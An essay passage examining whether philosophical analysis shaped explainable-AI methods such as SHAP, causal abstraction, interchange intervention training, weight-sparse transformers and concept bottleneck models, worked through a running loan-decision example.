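Other methods start from Woodward's interventionist account. Watson takes two conditions from it. Setting the facts in an explanation to their actual values must produce the outcome, and changing them in some specified way must produce a different one. In his example, a model diagnoses Jack, a patient with no symptoms, with a rare disease. If the model does not give the same diagnosis for a copy of Jack's file that lists a lower heart rate, Jack's heart rate was responsible for the diagnosis.

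Whether a fact is sufficient usually depends on what else is true. Suppose the lender takes five past applicants with incomes of 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60 and sets each one's debt to 20. At that debt, the original formula refuses everyone with an income below 55, which is four of the five, so a debt of 20 is 80% sufficient for a refusal. If the lender then lowers the debt of those four to 10, the formula approves three of them. For those three, the higher debt was also necessary, meaning they would not have been refused without it.

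In 2021 Watson, Limor Gultchin, Ankur Taly and the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an algorithm built on these two notions. The user chooses a group of cases for comparison, a list of facts or combinations of facts that might explain the decision, and a threshold, such as 80%. The algorithm estimates how often each candidate would be enough for the outcome and returns the smallest ones that meet the threshold, so that an applicant doesn't have to read a long list of facts when two are enough.

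This definition leaves less for engineers to add, because it specifies which proportions to calculate. But the user still has to choose the group, and the result depends on that choice. If the five applicants had incomes of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, a debt of 20 would be only 20% sufficient for a refusal. Both figures are correct for their groups, so a well-paid applicant who wants to know how the lender treats people like her should ask for a comparison with other well-paid applicants.

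Philosophy deserves only part of the credit here too. Watson works in both philosophy and machine learning, and the idea of expressing necessity and sufficiency as these kinds of probabilities owes much to Pearl. Watson notes that at least two other groups designed tools to optimize directly for necessity and sufficiency at about the same time.

### Conditions that leave only one formula

A popular method called SHAP calculates how much each fact contributed to a score. It uses a game theory formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players.

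The unit that computes income − 2 × debt outputs the result if it is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 40 for an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, and 0 for a reference applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25. If we start with the reference applicant and change the income first, the output rises by 10, and changing the debt then adds 30. If we change the debt first, the output rises by 20, and changing the income then adds another 20. Shapley's formula averages each input's contribution over the possible orders, so income gets (10 + 20)/2 = 15 and debt gets (30 + 20)/2 = 25.

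Averaging may look like an arbitrary compromise, but Shapley derived it from conditions that any fair division should meet:

- The shares add up to the total, here 40.
- Two facts that always make the same difference get the same share.
- A fact that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each fact's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

He proved that only one formula meets all four conditions, so anyone who accepts them knows exactly what to calculate. This is a counterexample to the claim that conditions never provide a method for meeting them.

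The formula can still take a lot of computation. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations to check, and 50 facts have about 10¹⁵, so engineers usually estimate the shares from a sample of combinations. They also have to choose the reference applicant, which Shapley's conditions do not specify. If she had an income of 50 and a debt of 10, the unit would output 30 for her, and income would get all the credit for the remaining 10.

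Shapley's conditions show that the kind of work philosophers do can produce an explanation method, but because the conditions came from game theory, they don't show that philosophers themselves can produce one. Shapley stated what a concept requires and worked out what satisfies it. Philosophers analysing explanation try to do the same, though few have proved that only one answer satisfies their requirements.

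Even if only one explanation meets all the conditions, it may not answer the user's question. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim published proofs about methods that meet the first and last conditions, including SHAP. They showed that if the model can be sufficiently complicated, such a method may do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model would respond to a change.

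For example, suppose two networks take income as their only input. Both give a score of 0.2 for the reference income of 30 and 0.4 for the applicant's income of 40. The shares must add up to the difference between the two scores, so income gets a share of 0.2 in both networks. But above 40, the score keeps rising in the first network and falls in the second. An applicant who takes the 0.2 to mean that earning more would raise the score will be wrong about the second network.

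Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what the user wants to know, and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, an engineer can raise the income in the file and look at the new score. Shapley's conditions are still reasonable for dividing credit despite the proofs, but someone who wants to change a decision does not necessarily need a division of credit.

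### Checking for an algorithm inside a network

All of these methods treat the network as a whole. Causal abstraction is a definition of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm internally. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an engineer thinks that it first computes a + b and then adds c. She proposes that certain units hold a + b. Her algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interfering with those units always has the same effect on the network as interfering with a + b has on the algorithm. More exactly, with a fixed translation from the network's values to the algorithm's,

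translation of the network's values after a change = the algorithm's values after the matching change

The usual change is an interchange intervention. Suppose the engineer runs the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6. The normal outputs are 6 and 15. She then runs the base input again, but replaces the activity of the chosen units with their activity from the source run. If they hold a + b, the network should add 9 to 3 and output 12. If it still outputs 6, her hypothesis about the units is wrong.

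One swap isn't enough to show that the units hold a + b. If they held b + c, they would supply 11 from the source, the network would add the 1 from the base input, and the answer would also be 12. A source of 4, 5, 7 separates the two hypotheses, because the answer would be 12 if the units held a + b and 13 if they held b + c. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

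In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts applied this test to networks that classify how the meanings of two sentences are related. They searched each network for activity that played the role of a step in a logical procedure for the same task.

A network may also spread one quantity over several units. Suppose one unit holds (a + b) + c and another holds (a + b) − c. Neither unit holds a + b on its own, but half their sum equals it. The units hold 6 and 0 for the base input 1, 2, 3, and 15 and 3 for the source input 4, 5, 6. To swap in the source's a + b of 9 and keep the base's c of 3, the engineer must set the units to 12 and 6. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn such combinations by looking for a rotation of the network's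 activity that makes the swaps work.

### Training a network to have a chosen structure

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. They wrote down an algorithm and chose which parts of the network should carry out its steps. During training, they performed swaps and adjusted the weights whenever the network's answer differed from the algorithm's.

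Their smallest example is a network that should output yes only if two conditions, A and B, both hold. For the lender, these might be proof of identity and proof of income. Each is 1 if it holds and 0 if not.

first unit = 0.45 × A + 0.05 × B

second unit = 0.05 × A + 0.5 × B

The network answers yes if the two units add up to more than 1. It is right in all four cases, since the total is 1.05 when both conditions hold, 0.55 when only B does, 0.5 when only A does, and 0 otherwise. But it does not check A in one unit and B in the other. If we copy the first unit's 0.45 from a case where only A holds into a case where only B holds, the total is 0.95 and the network answers no. An algorithm that checked the conditions separately would answer yes here, because each check would have returned yes. Six of the 32 possible swaps give a wrong answer like this, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%.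 After a single training step on one swap, all 32 give the right answer, and the network is still correct in the four ordinary cases.

Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on larger networks. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits in a square, and the top left digit indicates which of the other three it should report. The training pictures never had certain digits in certain corners, such as a 1 in the top right, but the test pictures did. A network with ordinary training got none of the test pictures right, while one with interchange intervention training got 93.93% right. Interchange accuracy on the test pictures rose from 20.60% to 94.85%.

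Much of this improvement came from also copying a digit's activity from one corner to another, so that the network learned to treat the corners alike. Without this step, accuracy on the test pictures was 0.09%. Cutting and pasting the corners of the pictures themselves, with no swaps inside the network, worked nearly as well on this task, giving 90.90% accuracy and an interchange accuracy of 92.00%.

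The results were weaker in a task where a network had to follow commands to move around a grid. On commands with new combinations involving size, the share of exact answers rose from 41.67% to 65.65%. On action sequences longer than any in training, it rose only from 5.72% to 10.20%. When the network was also trained to output the algorithm's intermediate values, these figures reached 74.84% and 25.82%.

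The best evidence for explainability comes from a third task, in which a language model had to judge whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another. Networks trained on extra examples answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. Networks given interchange intervention training scored nearly 100% on both task accuracy and interchange accuracy when the researchers chose a suitable layer. Although both kinds of network did the task well, only the second kind demonstrably used the step that the researchers had chosen.

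The weights are therefore trained partly to satisfy a condition close to the original definition of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the error on the swaps is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Training a network this way comes much closer to producing an explainable model than using a definition only to evaluate a finished one.

However, as with explanatory faithfulness, the engineers still have to supply the algorithm. For the digits, the algorithm specified only how to choose a corner, not how to recognise the digit there, so the researchers knew how the network chose which digit to report but not how it recognised a 7. Similarly, the lender could train a network to estimate an applicant's income and debt from her letter and combine them as the loan formula does. It could then explain how the network combined the estimates, but it would not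 know how the network derived them from the letter.

The engineers also have to choose which units will carry out each step. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that different choices can give different results. With the digits, Geiger and colleagues also found that the method did not work if they chose layers too close to the output.

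### A test that any network can pass

Testing a finished network requires translating between its activity and the algorithm's steps, and the result depends heavily on which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow arbitrarily complicated reversible translations, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of practically any network that solves it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activity at every layer and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit.

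The reason is roughly the same as with the income checker, where a complicated enough translation could do the subtractions itself. Here, such a translation can identify each input from its pattern of activity, run the algorithm, and set the activity to whatever makes the network give the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even with networks that cannot do the task. They gave language models unfinished sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested for first checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, they found this algorithm in untrained models with random weights, and the swaps gave the correct result in up to 100% of cases. When they allowed only rotations, the match improved during training, roughly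 as the model got better at the task.

This suggests that researchers should insist on simple translations, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the restriction formally. Some small networks appear to store information in ways that no rotation would reveal. Researchers who forbid complicated translations may miss an algorithm that the network uses, but allowing them may lead researchers to find one that it doesn't use.

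One reply is that researchers should require translations to generalise. Sutter and colleagues suggest this after a further experiment, in which their flexible translation failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. They suggest that a translation which works only for names from training has memorised its examples.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They first point out that the problem is old in philosophy. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that on a naive definition of computing, almost any physical object carries out any computation, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Sutter and colleagues did not connect their work to this debate, but their theorem suggests that Chalmers's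 requirement isn't strict enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument.

They keep the definition as it is and accept that a network implements every algorithm that can be found in it with some translation, since the translation does in principle give someone a way to control the network. But they deny that each of these algorithms explains what the network does. Besides explaining the answers they have already seen, people usually want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that.

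They cite evidence that simpler translations do help. In a 2025 study, Jing Huang and colleagues used rotations to find the steps a model used to perform various tasks, such as judging whether a price lay between two numbers. Checking whether the model used the same steps on a variant of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira, helped predict whether it would answer correctly, sometimes where other methods failed.

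This is a good reply to the charge that causal abstraction is useless, but it means accepting the main point about the definition, that a perfect score on the swaps does not show that an algorithm explains a network. Researchers also need to specify which new inputs the translation must handle, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. The lender could get one verdict by testing a translation on applicants from another town and a different verdict by testing it on applications in another language.

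The objection is much weaker against interchange intervention training. In the 2021 experiments, Geiger, Wu and their co-authors chose the units in advance and read them directly, without a flexible translation that could itself perform the computation attributed to the network. The networks with ordinary training failed the same test. So the definition is safer as a specification for a new network than as a way to discover how an existing one works.

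### Where causal abstraction came from

Philosophers contributed to this definition more clearly than to Shapley's conditions or to the search for counterfactuals. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors say their key insight is that having a certain causal structure means satisfying counterfactual statements about interventions, and they cite the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock for it. They cite Pearl for the theory of interventions, along with a book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who worked in a philosophy department. But the formal definition of abstraction came mainly from a 2019 AI conference paper by Sander Beckers and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

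Icard is a philosopher at Stanford and a co-author of the main papers on causal abstraction in neural networks. His contribution is clearest in the theory. He is the last-named author of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which offers the framework as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and he led the writing of the 2025 reply. The paper on interchange intervention training lists eight authors, including Icard, and marks Geiger, Wu and Lu as equal contributors. The training method was therefore joint work, and Icard did more than set a goal for engineers to meet.

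Researchers would have swapped activity between runs even without the philosophical definition. Jesse Vig and colleagues did so in 2020, the year of Geiger's first paper on the technique, taking the idea from the statistical study of how causes work through intermediate steps. Many interpretability researchers now call it activation patching and use it without mentioning abstraction. The training method depends more on the definition. To correct a network after a swap, engineers need to know what the right answer would have been, and they get it by making the matching change in the algorithm.

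## Models built to be explainable

Engineers can use interchange intervention training to make a network follow a known algorithm at a few chosen steps. Other researchers have designed whole models so that people can understand how they reach their outputs, and these models best fit the phrase "explainable architecture". If philosophical analysis produced any of these models, the papers that introduced them should contain evidence of this, such as a citation of philosophical work, a philosopher among the authors or a design choice that follows from a definition.

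### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known argument for such models in 2019. She urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She argued that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because one that was always right could replace it. For example, the small decision tree that imitated the loan network was sometimes wrong about the network.

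Rudin disputed the usual objection that interpretable models predict less well, arguing that it is often false for well-organised data such as criminal records. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. She also argued that because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple.

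*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that science often advances through simplifications. A biologist may want to understand a disease, not the network that predicts it. If an imperfect explanation of the network suggests a hypothesis, she can test it in the laboratory. This is a good defence of post-hoc methods in science, but it does not help the refused applicant, who is asking about the network itself. Oh also cites proofs that support Rudin. They show that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and exactly faithful takes an impractical amount of computation.

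Rudin's own models came from statistics and optimisation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) expresses her proposal as the familiar training problem of minimising a model's errors, with the added condition that the model be interpretable to a given person. Engineers know how to minimise errors, but the interpretability condition is not yet in a form that a computer can use.

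### Predicting through named concepts

One way to fill the gap is to make the model state its conclusions in human terms before it decides. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave this design its current name, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. For the lender, it would work in two stages. A neural network reads the applicant's file and gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list. A simple formula then turns those scores into a decision, without seeing anything else in the file:

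risk = 0.5 × low income + 0.6 × heavy debt − 0.4 × steady job

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.3. An applicant with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 has a risk of 0.10 + 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.44, mainly because of her debt. If she proves that most of the debt belongs to someone with the same name, a loan officer can change her debt score from 0.9 to 0.1. Her risk falls to −0.04 and she gets the loan.

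To train the model, the lender needs past files that someone has labelled with both the concepts and the outcomes. Training then reduces the error in both the concept scores and the final prediction.

Koh and colleagues presented their model as a return to an older idea. In 2009, computer vision researchers used attributes such as "striped" to recognise animals absent from their training pictures. A program trained without pictures of zebras could still recognise one by its stripes and horse-like shape. The 2009 researchers wanted to recognise more animals with fewer pictures, not to satisfy a theory of explanation.

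### Scores that carry more than their names

Concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two applicants have the same income and the same scores for heavy debt (0.3) and steady job (0.6). The network gives the first a score of 0.7 for low income and the second 0.9, because the second lives in a postcode where many people default. Their risks are 0.29 and 0.39, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. Income is printed as the reason for the difference, even though the postcode caused it.

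Training both stages together rewards the network for doing this. The concept labels are only "yes" or "no", and both scores are on the "yes" side, so the network can vary the score within that range to pass on any information that improves the final prediction.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from Guide Labs, which trains such models, gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. An engineer could predict exactly how changing the score would affect the output and still be wrong about what the score means. One remedy is to train the second stage on the true labels instead of the network's scores, as Barbiero and colleagues do in their experiments. Training then doesn't reward the first stage for encoding extra information, such as the postcode, in its scores.

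### Removing most of the connections

A bottleneck makes the last step readable but leaves the network before it opaque. OpenAI's researchers tried to make every step easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, they trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

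This is a crude solution to the problem in the loan model, where the count of facts didn't show how to adjust the weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights, and a separate step enforces the count.

To test whether sparse models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. What remained is called a circuit. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

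The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network copies the type of the opening mark.

Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list, which determines how many brackets should close it. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the network treats an average above 0.05 as a nested list. Two open brackets among 20 symbols give 0.1, so the network correctly detects the nesting, but the same two among 80 symbols give 0.025, so it misses it. The researchers therefore expected long lists to fool the network, and they were right. Predicting an unexpected mistake is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a tidy diagram would be. Long lists also fooled ordinary networks of similar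 ability.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of comparable ability, so the researchers do not expect to build leading models this way. At a given size, removing more weights makes the model less capable. A larger model can be both more capable and more interpretable, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

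A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits, since one weight may take part in many circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a much larger share than in an ordinary network.

### Where sparsity came from

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* was written entirely by researchers at OpenAI and cites no philosophical work. Its references include earlier interpretability research and decades of engineering on smaller networks. One of the oldest, *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), took little more than its title from neuroscience and removed weights to make networks smaller and better at generalising.

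*Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (Robinson, 2026) describes work by the statisticians Veronika Ročková and Edward George on factor analysis, which looks for hidden causes behind things that vary together. Often, infinitely many versions of a model fit the same data equally well. Their algorithm moves between these versions during fitting and settles on one with as many zeros as possible, so that each hidden factor affects only a few variables. The reasoning is the same as Rudin's, that where many models fit, one should choose a model people can read.

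Nothing in the design of the networks that come closest to being readable at every step can be traced to philosophical analysis of explanation. This is the best evidence so far that philosophers can only define what explainability should be. However, the fact that engineers managed without such analysis doesn't show that it could never have led to an architecture.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

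In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger model, with about eight billion weights and training on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It applies the bottleneck idea to language. Just before the model chooses its next word, it passes its internal activity through a layer of concepts, and the score for each possible word is a sum:

word score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

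Suppose "loan" gets 2.1 from a concept for consumer credit, 0.6 from one for formal tone and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total score of 3.0. An engineer can calculate, without running the model again, that switching off the consumer credit concept lowers the score to 0.9.

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for this, so Guide Labs made one. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,000 concepts. They then trained another program to label the rest of the training text. Steerling also has about 101,000 concepts that it learned without labels, because no list covers everything in ordinary writing.

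By Guide Labs' own figures, Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller test models, adding the concept layer reduced performance modestly. The loss did not grow with scale, and the concepts became easier to tell apart as the models grew. The concept layer has much smaller drawbacks than weight sparsity, but it also explains less. Steerling shows which concepts favoured a word, but the layers that detected those concepts remain an ordinary opaque network, and Guide Labs does not claim to have made them transparent.

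Barbiero and colleagues, who are outside the company, measured how far Steerling's output could change without a change in its most active named concepts, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. The figure fell below 0.1 once they included about 500 concepts. It was above 0.8 for the written reasoning of another model, Qwen2.5, so Steerling's concepts are much more closely tied to its answers than Qwen2.5's reasoning is to its own. But 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect for a single word, and when the researchers kept only 16, the model predicted worse. They also left the 101,000 unlabelled concepts out of the calculation, so the test does not show how much those matter.

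The technical report contains conceptual analysis. It lists five conditions for an interpretable model, including that the concepts take part in the computation, that people would recognise their descriptions, and that the remainder does not determine most of the output. Each condition corresponds to a design choice. For instance, a penalty during training limits the remainder's influence. Guide Labs says the recipe is not new and credits earlier machine learning work, including Koh's and Rudin's.

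### From premises to an architecture

Some researchers have tried to derive an architecture from a definition, which would be impossible if the limit claim were true. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a model as interpretable to someone if she can translate its input into her own terms, reason from there, and reach the same result as she would by translating its output.

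Nobody can directly check whether a large model meets this definition. If an applicant's file contains 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ possible files, too many to test. But if the decision depends on only ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check immediately. The need to verify the definition is therefore a reason to build models with a bottleneck, so that each decision depends only on a small set of concepts.

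*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) took this further by defining interpretability in terms of what must stay the same when something else changes. *The Standard Interpretable Model* developed the idea into a full derivation from three premises. These are that the model and the person must agree on what each concept means, the concepts alone must determine the output, and the model must combine the concepts in a way the person can follow.

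By the second premise, two applicants with the same concept scores must get the same decision, so the model may use nothing except those scores. That is a bottleneck. For the third, suppose that loan officers can only follow straight-line relationships. A straight line has the property that its value at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = [f(c + d) + f(c − d)] / 2

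The rule "0.6 × heavy debt" passes because at a score of 0.5 it gives 0.30, the average of its values at 0.3 (0.18) and 0.7 (0.42). Squaring the score fails because it gives 0.25 at 0.5, while the average of its values at 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.29. The only continuous rules that always pass are straight lines, so the decision must be a weighted sum of concepts plus a constant. The premises determine this form, but training still has to find the weights.

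Like Shapley's conditions, these premises supply a method as well as a standard. The derivation is less impressive as a discovery, because it produces a layout that Koh and colleagues had already built six years earlier. But it explains why their design works and shows how to change it for a different audience.

Philosophers did not do most of the deriving either. Barbiero and colleagues list Watson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi among earlier theorists of interpretability, and complain that none of this earlier work deduced methods from principles. Watson and Floridi had, however, helped build an algorithm based on conditions for necessity and sufficiency, though it explains finished models rather than designing new ones. The 2025 paper has a closer link to philosophy, since its co-author Alberto Termine had co-written a classification of kinds of opacity for a volume on the philosophy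 of AI.

### Checking what "low income" represents

Someone still has to check that a bottleneck's labels are accurate, whoever designs it. One of Harding's criteria for representation is that the network uses the information in a unit. If changing the unit changes the output, that is good evidence of such use in an ordinary network, but almost no evidence in a bottleneck, where the formula guarantees the result. Raising "low income" by 0.2 raises the risk by 0.1 whether the "low income" score tracks income, postcode or something unrelated.

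A useful test of a "low income" score is to change the postcode in an applicant's file, leave the income alone and see whether the score moves. *The Standard Interpretable Model* suggests another test. Its first premise requires scores to rise whenever the person would say that the concept applies more strongly. Suppose one applicant earns 27,000 and lives in a good postcode, and another earns 28,000 and lives in a bad one. The first should score higher for low income. If the first gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.9, the name "low income" is misleading. Training on yes-or-no labels would not reveal this, because both applicants are labelled "yes".

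Barbiero and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three models that researchers use to label pictures automatically. They made copies of one image with increasing amounts of red and checked whether each model ranked them correctly. All three made many mistakes, and two could give different answers depending on which picture came first. The researchers then used one model's internal activity to match each picture to examples already sorted by redness, and the ranking was perfect. This suggests that the model's internal activity contained the information needed to rank the pictures, but the model did not reliably connect it to the word "red".

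Guide Labs asked volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well various names fitted words typical of a concept's passages. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other volunteers 3.50, and names of different but similar-sounding concepts 2.72. So the names suit the passages, but the test didn't measure whether Steerling's internal score for a concept follows the same thing in new text. The program that labelled the training text was also imperfect. A language model rated the relevance of its labels for new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

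The OpenAI researchers also see conceptual work left to do. They measure interpretability by the size of a circuit, but say that size does not fully capture what people mean by "interpretability". Even a circuit with nine connections could be hard to understand if nobody knew what its units responded to.

### The part that nobody can read

It is also unclear whether a readable part makes a whole bottleneck model understandable. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. A pure bottleneck scored more than ten times worse than an ordinary model on a standard measure of next-word prediction. Adding a remainder, which carries whatever the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models.

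That conclusion depends on what one counts as the model. Suppose the concepts alone give an applicant a risk of 0.29, just low enough for a loan, but the remainder adds 0.05, so the lender refuses her. The lender can tell her exactly what the concepts contributed, but they favoured approval. The refusal was caused by the remainder, which nobody can interpret.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* sets two requirements to limit the damage from the remainder. The remainder must not affect how the readable part learns, so that switching it off gives engineers the model they would have had without it. It also must not change the effect of editing a concept. If an officer lowers her score for heavy debt from 0.3 to 0.1, her risk must still fall by 0.12, to 0.22.

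This is good design, and it came from asking what a remainder should not be allowed to do. But the second guarantee covers only edits to the score. If the applicant actually pays off her debt, her file changes and the remainder may change too, so she could still be refused. In Bohlender and Köhl's terms, the model is explainable with respect to what its concepts contribute, which is only one aspect of its decision.

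### Influence without citations

A defender of philosophy can reply that engineers don't cite everything that shaped their thinking, and sometimes this is clearly right. Barbiero and colleagues take their 2025 definition of a concept from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics in which a concept pairs a set of things with the set of descriptions true of all of them, and each set determines the other. "Heavy debt" would pair certain applicants with everything true of all of them. Since at least the seventeenth century, philosophers have distinguished the things a concept covers from the features it implies, and the founder of formal concept analysis built on that tradition.

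Research on causes offers a similar case. Robinson describes how Bryon Aragam and three colleagues, all then at Carnegie Mellon University, found a way to penalise a network for circular causal reasoning, such as treating a fire and an alarm as causes of each other. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had done founding work on learning causes from data in the university's philosophy department.

A citation can also suggest more philosophical influence than there was. *The Standard Interpretable Model* quotes Plato on things that never change, but its derivation uses the mathematics of symmetry from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and would be the same without him. Even the 2025 paper draws on formal concept analysis more for its definition of concepts than for its design. Once it allows for uncertainty, its concepts become scores between 0 and 1, which bottleneck models already used.

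Philosophy could have influenced the work on weight sparsity indirectly. The researchers thank Jack Lindsey, Samuel Marks and Lee Sharkey for discussions, and all three have engaged with philosophers' work in their own research. But nothing suggests that those discussions carried a philosophical idea into the design, and the engineering literature on removing weights is enough to explain the design. Philosophers have also recommended simplicity for centuries, but engineers can have a purely practical reason to remove weights, such as making a network run on a cheaper computer. Anyone who credits philosophy here needs to name an idea that the engineers would otherwise have lacked.
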